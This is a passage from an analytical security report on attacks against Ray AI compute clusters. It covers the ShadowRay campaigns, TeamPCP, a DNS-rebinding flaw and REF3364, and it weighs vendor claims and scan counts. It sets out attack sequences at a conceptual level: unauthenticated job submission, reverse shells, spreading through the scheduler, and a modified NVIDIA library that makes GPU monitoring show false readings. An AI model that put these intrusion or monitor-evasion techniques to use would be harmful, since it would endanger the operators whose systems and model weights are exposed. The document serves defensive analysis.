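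Authentication cannot prevent this, because the attacker's requests come from the controller. slurmd can confirm that SlurmUser sent a request to run a job as the serving team, but that does not prove that anyone on the team asked for the job. A kubelet has much the same problem, since it starts the pods that the API server assigns to its node. Admission rules do not help once an attacker controls the API server that applies them.

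Two-factor logins for researchers would not fix this weakness. Running less code as root on the nodes, as the orchestrator Flux does with a small helper program, would not fix it either unless that code also independently checked that the user approved the job. The company could give the 100 serving nodes their own controller, with no research users and very few administrators. Fewer people could then attack that controller, but it would still control which programs run on the nodes that hold the weights.

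## The ShadowRay attacks reported in March 2024

On 26 March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters by submitting jobs to them over the internet. Most of the clusters it identified already had a cryptocurrency miner or a remote connection to the attackers.

Ray's dashboard displays a history of jobs, so Oligo could read what the attackers had submitted. In Help Net Security's *AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), Avi Lumelsky, one of Oligo's three researchers on the case, said that traces in the Jobs API showed "exactly how the attackers did what they did." Oligo also published data from inside some machines, including lists of running processes and open connections to mining services. It did not explain how it obtained this data, though it was helping several companies secure their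 clusters at the time.

Oligo's report recommends the kind of security monitoring that the company sells, so Oligo had a commercial interest in making the danger look large. Oligo published the addresses of the attackers' servers and details of a mining account, which other researchers could check, but did not name the victims or say how many clusters it had examined in total.

### From a test job to a miner or a remote shell

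Oligo's records come from several clusters, so the order below is a reconstruction and not the log of a single break-in.

1. The attackers found Ray dashboards on public addresses. Oligo did not observe the search, but MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes scanning the internet as a way to do it.
2. They submitted a small test job, encoded to make it harder to detect. It made the cluster look up a web address belonging to Interactsh, a free service that records such look-ups. The record told the attackers that their code had run and on which machine.
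3. Other jobs opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attackers' server through which they could type commands. Firewalls often block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones like this.
4. On at least one machine they downloaded a script meant to give them root privileges. None of the 59 antivirus programs that checked the script on the website VirusTotal flagged it. Oligo did not say whether the script worked.
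5. They installed miners, including XMRig, NBMiner and a program for mining the currency Zephyr. Some copies of XMRig ran only in memory, which left no file on the disk for a scanner to find.

A miner usually connects to a mining pool, a service that combines the work of many miners and divides the earnings among them. The command that started one miner included the attackers' user name, which Oligo looked up in the pool's public ranking and found in 148th place out of 3,216. This is good evidence that the mining worked, but Oligo did not report how much money it earned.

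Because of the scale of the attacks and their sequence of steps, Oligo thought the attackers probably belonged to a well-established hacking group. But most of the tools it named were free to download, and scanning for open ports is easy to automate, so a few people without much skill could probably have done the same.

### Which secrets the attackers took

Oligo found many kinds of secrets on machines that the attackers controlled, but it reported direct evidence of theft for only one kind. These findings support a narrower claim than its statement that "a trove of sensitive information has been leaked" through the compromised servers.

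| Found on the machines | What an attacker could do with it | Theft observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Password hashes (passwords in scrambled form) | Try to work out the passwords | Yes; the attackers' jobs printed the file that stores them |
| Database credentials | Copy, change or encrypt whole databases | No, only possible |
| Private SSH keys | Log in to other machines | No, only possible |
| OpenAI tokens | Spend the victim's credit | No, only possible |
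| Hugging Face tokens | Open private repositories and replace models | No, only possible |
| Stripe tokens | Drain payment accounts | No, only possible |
| Slack tokens | Read and send messages | No, only possible |
| Credentials for AWS and other clouds | Copy data, code and secrets | No, only possible |
| Access to the Kubernetes API, in one case with administrator rights | Steal Kubernetes secrets and infect other programs | No, only possible |
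| Root privileges | Control the machine and read other programs' memory | Not something to steal, but at least one miner ran as root |

Even the theft of password hashes may have been of little use to the attackers. Linux normally lets only root read the file that stores them, so the jobs that read it almost certainly ran as root. But if those jobs ran in a container, as Ray jobs often do, the file may have contained no usable password hashes.

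The attackers may well have taken the other secrets too. Many were in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Anyone with a reverse shell under the same account could have displayed them with one command. Some machines also kept a history of earlier commands, which can contain passwords. Lumelsky said it was impossible to know exactly what the attackers had done with the sensitive information. Operators of exposed clusters therefore had good reason to replace every credential on them, even if no one had detected a theft.

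Some journalists did not distinguish exposed data from stolen data. SecurityWeek reported in *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* that the attackers were "stealing" database credentials, SSH keys and tokens as well as the hashes.

### Whether anyone stole model weights

No theft of model weights in this campaign has been publicly confirmed. Oligo wrote that an attacker could "steal models, and infect models during the training phase." It inferred this from the attackers' access to clusters that were running companies' AI systems. On one dashboard, it saw a model answering a user's query in real time. But it did not identify any copied model, any transfer of a model file or any victim who had confirmed such a loss.

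MITRE was similarly cautious in its two catalogues. In ATLAS, it wrote that adversaries "could collect" production models, but the only observation it gave in support was that the researchers had seen production workloads running. ATT&CK, its more general catalogue of attackers' methods, covers the campaign as C0045. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) lists ten techniques, including stealing password hashes and using the victims' GPUs for mining. None is in ATT&CK's category for sending stolen data out of a network.

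Oligo's report is the only source for the ATT&CK entry, so the entry does not independently confirm the attacks. MITRE created the entry in December 2024 with contributors from the technology company NEC. It lists the attacks as last seen in March 2024, but that is the month Oligo published its report, so the date is not evidence that the attacks stopped then.

Later accounts made stronger claims. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0*, which deals mainly with a later campaign, says the first attackers used the servers to "exfiltrate data from live AI workloads." Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* says the attacks led to "manipulated models." Oligo's original findings document no manipulated models, and the only data theft they document is of password hashes.

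Still, the lack of evidence of theft is weak reassurance, because Oligo's best source, the job history, could not have revealed most thefts. It contains commands submitted through the Jobs API, but not what an attacker later types into a reverse shell. An investigator would need records of network traffic or storage requests to find out whether someone copied a model, and usually only the victim and its cloud provider have those.

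A theft could also have been too small to notice. Copying the 800-gigabyte model described earlier might have shown up as unusual traffic. But Oligo's list of affected organizations includes medical and video analytics companies, and models for analysing images can be far smaller than large language models. A 500-megabyte model would take four seconds to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

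The attackers' known behaviour suggests they mainly wanted processing power. Mining earns money on almost any machine, and the attacker doesn't need to know what else is on it. To profit from stolen weights, an attacker has to find them, recognize that they are valuable, and use or sell them. Someone who wanted the weights could have entered through the same port and opened the same reverse shell.

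### How many servers and companies

Oligo's headline figure was "thousands" of compromised servers, while its report counted "hundreds" of compromised clusters. Both can be right, because a cluster often has many machines behind one public address. In that case, the attackers reached most of the servers through the few hundred that were exposed to the internet, although Oligo had described the thousands as "publicly exposed".

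Lumelsky told Help Net Security that most of the clusters contained "hundreds to thousands of servers," which makes the total harder to believe. If there were only 200 compromised clusters and just over half had 200 servers each, the attackers would have had more than 20,000 servers. Either the headline total was far too low or the typical cluster was much smaller than he suggested. Oligo did not publish the cluster sizes needed to determine which.

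Counts of public addresses are more reliable. Oligo put the number of exposed addresses at about 500 in TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, and said that this could mean hundreds of organizations. Two days after Oligo's report, the internet-scanning company Censys found 315 hosts with exposed Ray dashboards, according to its *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). Some operators may have closed their ports by then, and two scans rarely find exactly the same machines.

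Censys counted exposed dashboards but did not check whether attackers had used them. It also reported that 77% of the hosts had an exposed login page. Ray's dashboard had no login of its own at the time, so the login pages must have come from other software. The Jobs API may have been protected if that software was a proxy in front of the dashboard, but it may have been accessible without a password if the software was an unrelated program on the same machine.

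Both counts suggest a few hundred exposed clusters, which is hard to reconcile with claims about thousands of companies. VentureBeat's *Anyscale addresses critical vulnerability on Ray framework but thousands were still exposed* reported that attackers had gained access to "thousands of companies' AI production workloads." Oligo had encouraged this reading by referring in its summary to "thousands of companies and servers" as exposed, although its introduction mentioned only hundreds of companies.

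### When the attacks began

Oligo said that attackers had been exploiting the flaw for seven months. The period started on 5 September 2023, 203 days, or slightly less than seven months, before the report. The first miner that Oligo noticed dates from 21 February 2024, 34 days before the report.

In its main account of the timing, Oligo said the address of the machine with this miner had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September. It concluded only that the break-in "might have started" before researchers disclosed the flaw. The open port means attackers could have entered from that date, but it doesn't prove they did.

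Oligo gave better evidence for the date in a screenshot caption, which dates the oldest reverse shell that Oligo saw on a Ray cluster to 5 September 2023. If this date is correct, at least one attack took place eight days after Bishop Fox notified Anyscale and more than two months before anyone published the flaw. The attackers would not have needed advance knowledge of the researchers' work, because Ray's documentation explained how to submit a job.

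Oligo claimed a seven-month compromise for only "some" of the machines, and Lumelsky said his team had observed hundreds of compromised clusters in the previous three weeks. One early reverse shell therefore does not mean that the whole campaign lasted seven months. The attacks may have started with a few clusters in September and spread widely in early 2024, or Oligo may not have been looking before then.

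### The estimate of almost a billion dollars

Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars, but it did not publish the calculation. The only price it gave was the annual cost of renting a GPU machine from AWS, which could reach $858,480. That is $98 an hour, roughly what AWS charged at the time for a server with eight H100s, then among NVIDIA's most powerful accelerators.

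At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. But one of the compromised machines Oligo showed had A6000 GPUs, which are much cheaper to rent. The attackers may also have had the machines for much less than a year. If they had used all 1,165 for the 34 days between the first miner Oligo noticed and the company's report, the rent would have been about $93 million, even at AWS's top price.

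GPU prices are also a poor guide to what the attackers earned. NBMiner uses GPUs, but on some machines Oligo found XMRig mining Zephyr, a cryptocurrency whose mining method favours CPUs.

The estimate changed its meaning as others repeated it. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), a project by MITRE and several companies, presented it as the cost to users of "hijacked machines and compute time." A company that already rents a server by the hour pays the same whether or not a miner is running on it. The company loses money if the miner slows the company's work or if the extra load makes Ray's autoscaler rent more machines. Oligo did not estimate either loss.

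### Anyscale's response

Anyscale blamed the attacks on misconfigured clusters. It told Help Net Security on 28 March that a cluster installed with the default configuration or according to the documentation was not vulnerable. MITRE, however, wrote in ATLAS that Ray dashboards listen on all network interfaces by default. Ray's start command normally makes the dashboard available only on the same machine, but many of the deployment templates that Oligo criticized override that setting.

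Anyscale also said that no user or customer had reported malicious activity. This is weak evidence that the attacks were rare. Its customers mostly used its commercial platform, which authenticated requests. People who had downloaded Ray for free had no contract with Anyscale and no particular reason to contact it, and victims may not have known that a miner was running on their clusters.

On 27 March Anyscale released the port checker described earlier. The company recommended running it on a cluster's head node and, to be thorough, on every worker node. Anyscale also published the testing server's code so that users could run their own server. It said it might collect the addresses and open ports sent to its own server, partly to learn how common the problem was. Any such count would probably have missed the most careless operators, who were unlikely to run the check.

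The program only looked for open ports, though TechTarget called it an "authentication tool" and told readers that authentication would arrive in Ray 2.11. Jiajun Yao added the port check to Ray's command line on 3 April (Yao (2024), in *[Core] Add ray check-open-ports cli*), but token authentication came more than a year later.

The port checker could help an operator find exposed ports, but it did not check for signs of an earlier intrusion. If an attacker had opened a reverse shell in February and the operator closed port 8265 in March, the checker would report no open ports. The reverse shell could keep working because the victim's machine initiates that connection. Any keys or tokens the attacker had copied would also remain valid until the operator replaced them.

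## Attacks on Ray clusters from late 2024 to 2026

On 18 November 2025, Oligo Security reported a second campaign against exposed Ray clusters, which it named ShadowRay 2.0. The attackers were different from those in the campaign reported in March 2024, but they got in the same way, by submitting jobs to a Jobs API that required no password. They then used Ray to spread their malware to the other nodes.

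Oligo noticed the attacks in early November 2025. It wrote that the operation could have been active since September 2024, but did not explain the basis for that date or say how many clusters the attackers took over. It counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers at the time, though CyberScoop pointed out that only a portion had been confirmed as vulnerable or compromised.

The attackers, who used the name IronErn440, kept their malware on the code-hosting site GitLab. Each infected machine fetched the current version every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November after a report from Oligo. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

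### How Ray spread the malware

As in the first campaign, the attackers began with a small test job that made a vulnerable cluster contact an outside server. Further jobs counted the machine's processors and searched for AWS credentials. When a job failed, the attackers read the error message in Ray's job logs, corrected their code and tried again. Oligo thinks a language model wrote much of this code, because it was full of explanatory comments that an attacker has no reason to include.

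A short Python program then spread the attack across the cluster. It requested a list of the running nodes from Ray and created one task for each node to download and run a script. The program assigned each task to its node with node affinity, an ordinary scheduling option for work that has to run on a particular machine, and Ray handled the tasks like any others.

In most intrusions, an attacker who controls one machine has to find the next one on the network and then needs a password, a key or a software flaw to get into it. Firewalls between machines and monitoring for failed logins, the usual defenses, are of little use when the orchestrator starts the attacker's program, because it already has permission to do so. The Hacker News (2025) noted that the attackers reached nodes that did not face the internet. The cloud security company Wiz also describes the spread as relying entirely on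 legitimate features, with no additional exploits, although its account closely follows Oligo's.

Spread is therefore harder to prevent than entry. An operator can block entry with one firewall rule, but the rule does not change what a job can do after Ray accepts it. The malicious package in the earlier example, which arrived with an employee's data-cleaning job, could have used the same program to run on all the nodes that served the 800-gigabyte model. Removing the node affinity option would not help much either, because a hostile job could submit more tasks than a few nodes can hold, and Ray would place the rest on other nodes.

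The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers used the method to install miners, but a thief could also use it to collect a model's slices from several nodes.

Another of their programs was less well suited to large clusters. It added up the processors and GPUs in the whole cluster and submitted a job that requested 60% of them, which Oligo interprets as a way to avoid attention. But Ray has to fit the resources reserved for a single process on one node, so on a cluster of ten nodes with eight processor cores each, a request for 48 cores would wait forever. If the program requested the full 60% for a single process, as Oligo's description suggests, it would have worked mainly on single-machine clusters.

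Oligo also calls the campaign self-propagating because the attackers used infected clusters to look for other exposed Ray dashboards. In Oligo's account, however, a newly found cluster first contacted a server that the attackers were watching, and the attackers then sent it the full malware. A worm in the strict sense copies itself to the next victim without its author's involvement, but here the attackers, or a program of theirs, apparently took part in each new infection.

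### The thousand-node cluster and the 240-gigabyte archive

The largest compromised cluster that Oligo described had more than a thousand active nodes. The attackers' software was using all the processing power on about 60% of the cluster. Oligo put the cost of renting such a cluster at more than $3 million a year in one passage and $4 million in another.

Those prices suggest that the cluster was not used for training large models. At $3 million a year, a thousand nodes cost $3,000 each, or about 34 cents an hour. Oligo gives a price of $3 to $4 an hour for a single A100, an NVIDIA accelerator introduced in 2020. At $3 an hour, the entire $3 million would have rented only about 114 A100s for the year. Most of the nodes must therefore have been ordinary machines without expensive accelerators. The case is good evidence that Ray can spread malware widely, but not that the attackers had reached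 a leading AI laboratory.

Oligo also found a compromised server with a network folder containing source code, AI models and datasets. It did not say whether this server belonged to the thousand-node cluster. The material was in a 240-gigabyte compressed archive, which Oligo described in a caption as "Petabytes after extraction."

That is almost certainly wrong. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so the contents would have to have been compressed by a factor of more than 4,000. The method used in ordinary zip and gzip files cannot exceed a factor of about 1,032, even for a file of all zeros. With that method, an archive this size could hold at most 248 terabytes, about a quarter of a petabyte. Some other formats can compress further, but only with extremely repetitive data. Model weights shrink little because they have few patterns that a compression program can use, and images and video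 are usually compressed already. If everything in the archive had shrunk to a fifth of its size, it would unpack to 1.2 terabytes.

The exposure is no less serious at the smaller figure, because a thief would have to copy only the 240 gigabytes, which takes a little over three minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the archive had contained only uncompressed weights at two bytes each, it could have held a model of 120 billion weights. Oligo did not identify the models or report that anyone had copied the archive. But the finding confirms that a shared folder, the easiest of the four routes in the 800-gigabyte example, can expose models on a real Ray cluster.

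### Passwords, cloud roles and models

Oligo has stronger evidence of stolen credentials than it had in 2024. It reports that the attackers found MySQL credentials in a job's environment variables and configuration files and exfiltrated them. The credentials gave administrator access to a company's production database. Oligo also saw cloud credentials and other access tokens on compromised machines, and machines that could use roles for Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, but it does not report that the attackers used those roles.

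The attackers had root on at least some machines. One of their scripts tried the home directories of several accounts until it added the attackers' SSH key to root's list of accepted keys. They also left reverse shells open, one for 22 hours, and installed services that restarted their malware. Closing port 8265 would not have removed the key, the shells or the services.

Some of the machines held companies' own models, including a file of weights saved in PyTorch's pickle format. Oligo wrote that attackers "could steal them" but did not show that anyone had. A pickle file can run code when a program loads it, so an intruder who can change one may also be able to use it to run malicious code. Newer versions of PyTorch block this by default, but developers can turn the protection off.

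The attackers' other known activities were mining and attacks on websites. After moving to GitHub, they joined a mining pool and reached first place among more than 100 miners. The pool was small, so the rank is little guide to their earnings. They also used a tool that overloads a server with unfinished connections. At least one target was on a port that mining pools commonly use, so the attackers may have been trying to disrupt their competitors. On the Ray clusters, they killed rivals' mining processes and changed firewall settings to keep other intruders out.

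### TeamPCP's use of Ray

From December 2025, a group called TeamPCP attacked Ray. According to the security company Flare, the group also looked for unprotected interfaces to Kubernetes, the database Redis and Docker, a program that runs containers. One of its scripts scanned large ranges of internet addresses for Docker and Ray. When the script found an open Ray dashboard, it submitted a job that installed the group's software. Infected machines then helped with the scanning.

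Another of TeamPCP's scripts placed a privileged pod on every node of a Kubernetes cluster, for a purpose similar to that of its Ray jobs. In the earlier example of a company without admission rules, a researcher's stolen credential allowed the same thing. The Ray jobs needed no credential, but the Kubernetes script needed an unprotected interface or a token with enough permissions. It is unclear how many of the group's victims ran Ray, and there is no public evidence that the group took model weights from them.

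### A job submitted by a web page

ShadowRay 2.0 and TeamPCP depended on operators who had exposed Ray to the internet, but CVE-2025-62593 also endangered people who had not. Ray's start command normally makes the dashboard available only on the same machine, so outsiders can't connect to it directly. However, a developer who tries out Ray on a laptop also runs a browser there, and the browser runs code from every website the developer visits.

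Browsers have a rule against this sort of misuse. A page may freely exchange data only with its own origin, which consists of a protocol, a site name and a port. The rule refers to the site's name, while the network delivers data to numerical addresses. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker changes which address the name stands for. Against Ray, the attack could go like this:

1. The developer opens a malicious page or a page with a malicious advertisement. The browser looks up the attacker's site name, receives the address of the attacker's server and loads the page from port 8265 there.
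2. The attacker changes the record for the name so that it now points to the developer's own machine.
3. The page sends another request to the same name and port. The browser still regards this as the page's own site, but the request now goes to the Ray dashboard.
4. Ray accepts the request as a job and runs the attacker's code.

To block requests from browsers, Ray's developers had made its server reject any request whose User-Agent header, a line in which a program identifies itself, began with "Mozilla", as the major browsers' headers do. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, explains that this check was inadequate because browsers can modify the header. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62593*, a web page could get past the check this way in Firefox and Safari. The flaw has a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and was fixed in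 Ray 2.52.0.

On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI* reported that federal agencies had three days to install the patch or stop using Ray, one of the shortest deadlines CISA sets. The security company VulnCheck had also recorded exploitation. The listing shows that someone used the flaw, but not how many developers were affected or what the attackers took.

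Finding every vulnerable copy of Ray may be difficult. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) notes that Ray is often installed as a Python package within a machine learning environment, rather than as a separate application that would be in a company's inventory. A developer may have installed it months earlier for an experiment, or it may have been installed as a dependency of another package.

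A laptop rarely holds a company's most valuable model, but it often holds SSH keys and cloud credentials for the systems that do. Some developers also connect port 8265 on their laptop to a remote cluster through an encrypted tunnel, so they can use the dashboard without exposing it. With such a tunnel open, a malicious page's request to the laptop would have reached the cluster and run the attacker's job there.

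The flaw weakens Anyscale's premise that a private network is a sufficient boundary. A firewall blocks connections from outside, but in this attack a browser inside the network sent the request. Anyscale had feared that a password would give users a false sense of security, but a required token would have stopped this attack even with the faulty browser check, because the malicious page would not have known the token. Ray introduced optional tokens in the same version that fixed the flaw.

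The attack works only if the developer is running Ray while visiting the page, uses a suitable browser, and keeps the page open until the domain name resolves to a different address. It would not reach a cluster that accepts connections only from a few servers without browsers. A network boundary can therefore still stop the attack, but it has to exclude the computers developers use to browse the web, which are usually the ones they submit jobs from.

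Ray 2.54.0 fixed a related flaw, CVE-2026-27482. The browser check did not cover delete requests, so a web page could delete jobs or shut down a model-serving application, but it could not run code.

### Falsified GPU readings in REF3364

An intrusion in autumn 2026, which the security company Elastic calls REF3364, involved only three hosts, but the attackers hid their mining more thoroughly. They entered through an exposed Ray job agent and installed miners, a rootkit and an altered copy of an NVIDIA library, according to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026).

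A job agent is the process that starts a submitted job on a node. Ray's dashboard server normally passes jobs to the agent, but the agent also accepts connections on its own port, 52365 by default. If an operator blocks the dashboard's port, 8265, but leaves the agent's port open, jobs can still be submitted through the agent.

The attackers' first shell had the permissions of the account that ran Ray. They later had root, but how they got it is unknown. Running Ray under an ordinary account may have slowed them down, but it would have done little to protect model weights, since Ray's jobs normally run under that same account. The attackers would have needed root mainly to hide, since installing a rootkit and changing a system-wide library usually require it.

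The altered library was NVML, which programs use to read each GPU's activity and memory use from NVIDIA's driver. NVIDIA's command-line tool and Ray's dashboard both get their GPU readings from it. Changing the library can therefore make several monitoring programs show the same false values, so an administrator who compares them would see no discrepancy.

Oligo had claimed that the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers also hid GPU mining from Ray's dashboard, but with weaker evidence. It showed a machine on which programs occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while the dashboard reported 0% utilization. A loaded model waiting for a request would produce the same readings. The attackers later downloaded Rigel, a GPU miner, so they probably mined on some GPUs, but these readings do not prove that they hid it.

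To detect falsified readings, an operator needs a measurement that the compromised machine does not control, such as electrical power use. An H100 GPU can draw up to 700 watts under full load and far less when idle, so a server whose eight GPUs are reported as idle should not be using several kilowatts. Power measurements would not reveal someone copying model weights, which takes little computation.

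### Privileges and weights in the four cases

Mining is much easier to notice than the theft of model files. A miner has to keep running to earn money and uses processing power that other people want, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave within minutes. The last column of the table is therefore better evidence of what investigators have been able to see than of whether any theft took place.

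| Case | Entry | Privileges found | Spread | Weights present | Weights shown to be taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay 2.0, reported November 2025 | Exposed Jobs API | Root on some machines; database administrator's credentials; cloud roles | To every running node through Ray's scheduler; infected clusters also searched for others | Yes, on some machines | No |
| TeamPCP, from December 2025 | Exposed Ray dashboards, among other services | Unclear for Ray; privileged pods on Kubernetes | Automated scanning from infected machines; every node on Kubernetes | Unknown | No |
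| CVE-2025-62593, listed by CISA in August 2026 | A web page in a developer's browser | Those of the account running Ray | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| REF3364, autumn 2026 | Exposed Ray job agent | The Ray account's, then root | Three hosts | Unknown | No |

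## Internet scans for exposed clusters

In November 2025, Oligo Security counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, compared with the "few thousand" it had seen in early 2024. The 2025 count is the largest figure in the public evidence on Ray, but also one of the least reliable. The data came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and Oligo noted that some of the servers were honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers.

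### How a scanner finds a dashboard

IPv4, the older and still most common internet address format, allows about four billion addresses, few enough for a scanner to try them all. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, describe how the company Censys does this in two phases. First, its machines send a short connection request to an address and port. If something answers, a second program connects again, identifies the protocol in use and stores the reply. The second phase is necessary because an answer to the first request does not reliably mean a service is running there.

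The scanner then compares the stored reply with features of known products. Public search templates listed in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-48023* (2023) identify Ray by the dashboard's icon or words on its page.

The total also depends on how the scanner groups its results. An address that offers Ray on five ports counts as one host but five services. A cluster of a thousand nodes behind one public address also counts as one host.

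Censys checks about 100 common ports every day but needs nine months to try every port on every address. Cloud servers may last only a few hours, so a search engine that keeps records for a long time will list many servers that no longer exist.

### Reachable, Ray, open to jobs, compromised

People often use "exposed" for four different things, each of which takes a different test.

| Quantity | Evidence needed | Public figures for Ray |
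|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Something accepts a connection on a port that Ray uses | Not reported |
| Confirmed as Ray | The reply could only have come from Ray | 315 hosts in March 2024 (Censys); over 230,000 in November 2025, including decoys (Oligo Security) |
| Able to accept an unauthenticated job | The Jobs API responds to a stranger who has no password or token | An unspecified "portion" of the 230,000 |
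| Compromised | The job history, running processes or network traffic reveal an intruder | Hundreds of clusters in March 2024 (Oligo Security) |

Even the figures in the second row are less exact than its label suggests, because they count replies that resemble Ray's. Oligo's "portion" covers servers "confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised," so it combines the last two rows.

The security company Tenable sells a scanner that checks separately for visible Ray dashboards and for dashboards that let strangers run code. *Ray Dashboard Detection* only reports that a dashboard is present and is rated "info", the lowest level. *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) reports that a stranger could run code through the Jobs API and is rated "critical". The difference between the two quantities has grown since Ray 2.52.0 introduced tokens, because a dashboard can now be visible from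 the internet and still reject jobs.

Submitting a job would show whether an exposed Ray cluster accepts jobs from strangers, but it would mean running code on someone else's machine without permission, which is illegal in many countries. A scanner can instead make a harmless request, such as one for the list of existing jobs. If Ray returns the list to a stranger, it will probably accept a job as well, although a proxy in front of it may allow reading and block submissions.

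In *Trust but Verify*, Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025) checked the labels that Shodan and two competitors attach to servers they consider vulnerable by scanning about 105,000 combinations of address and port for 37 flaws. When Shodan had inferred a flaw from a server's reported software version, more than 95% of its labels were wrong. When it had sent a request designed to test for the flaw, its labels were mostly correct, but it had missed many vulnerable servers. A version number also cannot show whether a Ray cluster is open.

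Compromise is harder still to see from outside without a job history like the one Oligo used.

### From a few thousand to 230,000

Oligo's two totals probably count different things. The 2024 total must have included machines behind the public addresses, whereas Shodan detects only what responds at a public address, normally the head node. A better comparison for the 2025 total is therefore the roughly 500 addresses that Oligo gave TechTarget in 2024, or Censys's 315 hosts. The 2025 total is about 730 times Censys's count, which would require the number of exposed dashboards to have doubled roughly every two months for 20 months.

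If each of the 230,000 entries were the head node of a cluster as large as Lumelsky described in 2024, the clusters would contain more than 20 million machines. Most of the entries must be very small installations, duplicates or not Ray at all.

Oligo's report is inconsistent about the starting point. It gives the number as "a few thousand", but a caption under its map of Shodan results describes more than 200,000 instances as a "10x increase", which implies about 20,000 around the time of the first report. The higher figure is more than 60 times what Censys found in March 2024. If the caption is right, Shodan's matches for Ray may have included many decoys or false matches from the beginning.

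Censys is unlikely to have missed nearly all the real dashboards. Durumeric and colleagues, who work for Censys, report that it finds at least 33% more live services than competing search engines and scans the relevant ports more often after someone publishes a new flaw. They ran the comparison themselves, but even a large bias would not explain a 60-fold gap.

### How decoys inflate a count

The closest parallel is Confluence, a program for sharing documents within a company. Baines, in *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, began with about 240,000 hosts that Shodan had matched to Confluence. One host's reply contained Confluence's characteristic line, but the host also had the icon of a different company's network equipment and identified itself as a storage device. Whoever built it had combined these features so that it would appear in searches for all three products.

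Baines narrowed the list by requiring further details of a real Confluence server, such as a particular cookie and a piece of text from the login page. Many of the remaining decoys were convincing, but they all sent the same session identifier, while a real server generates a new one for each visitor. Removing those left about 4,200 hosts, which meant that decoys had outnumbered real servers by more than 50 to one.

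Some attackers choose their targets from Shodan because scanning the internet themselves risks detection, so operators design decoys to appear in popular Shodan searches. Researchers who use the same searches to measure exposure therefore count the decoys too. Ray is easy to imitate, since a decoy needs only the outward features of a default installation open to the network, as *InferD* (2026) notes in presenting a framework for building decoys of AI services.

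If the same share of Oligo's 230,000 matches were real, about 4,000 would be Ray servers. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody has published a similar filtering of the Ray results. Even so, 4,000 is almost 13 times what Censys found in 2024, so exposure may have grown considerably even though the headline figure is far too high. Oligo's total is also close to the 236,000 Confluence decoys that Baines found. A group of decoys that size could account for nearly all the Ray matches if its owners had added Ray's features, but the similar totals may be a coincidence.

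Such counts can jump quickly, as scans for other products show. Censys once saw the number of hosts that appeared to run Connect Secure, a program for remote access to company networks, double almost overnight. The number of services rose even faster, although a normal installation has only one or two, and the new hosts had security certificates for domains that looked too good to be true. Censys concluded that the hosts were probably honeypots. In Censys' *Ollama Drama*, the main warning sign was again a large number of unrelated services on one host. More than half of the hosts with open copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, were in a single Amazon network, and Censys suspected that many were honeypots.

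Changes in a search engine's methods can also affect its totals. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that the same Shodan search for Ollama found 1,139 servers in September 2025 and more than 25,000 in April 2026. It suggests that Shodan had become better at recognizing Ollama, but that this probably doesn't explain the whole 22-fold rise. Errors can distort totals too. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, described how Shodan's count of honeypots in one Chinese academic network rose from about 600 addresses to more than 7.5 million within a month, and thought a mistake was the most likely cause.

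Oligo published a Shodan chart of the growth in exposed Ray clusters since April 2024. To find out how much of that growth comes from real clusters, a researcher could use checks like those for Confluence and Connect Secure, looking for sudden jumps in the chart, hosts that offer Ray on dozens of ports, and identical replies where those from real clusters would differ.

### Independent counts

No independent count has confirmed the 230,000. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet and warns network owners, does not appear to have published a figure for Ray, and neither does runZero, a company that helps businesses find the devices on their networks. A Shadowserver count would be useful because its statistics separate the "population" of reachable services from scans that also assess their security, according to its *Dashboard overview*.

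Censys found 183,000 addresses with AI services in October 2025 and more than 294,000 in early 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The October total for the entire category is lower than Oligo's total for Ray alone a month later, but the two counts may hardly overlap. In a preview of its report, Censys names Ollama, Langflow, LiteLLM and several other kinds of AI software as part of the category, but not Ray.

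Academic work has focused on programs that answer queries with language models. *InferD* cites a study of 320,102 such services, all publicly reachable, across 15 frameworks, which found that missing authentication was widespread. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) measures exposed Ollama servers over time. Ollama has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach a server can copy or delete its models. Both studies make it plausible that many people leave AI software open to the internet, but neither measures how many of them run Ray.

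### Lava's scans of GPU servers

The security company Lava looked for a tool that is easier to identify, NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which publishes readings from the GPUs in a server. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, Lava ran four scans between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the tool without requiring a password. These servers had over 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organizations.

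The tool reports a unique identifier for every GPU, so Lava could avoid counting the same GPU twice, even if its address changed. A count of dashboards lacks this protection against duplicates. A decoy could still report fake identifiers, and the total covers all four scans, so fewer than 12,000 GPUs may have been exposed at any one time.

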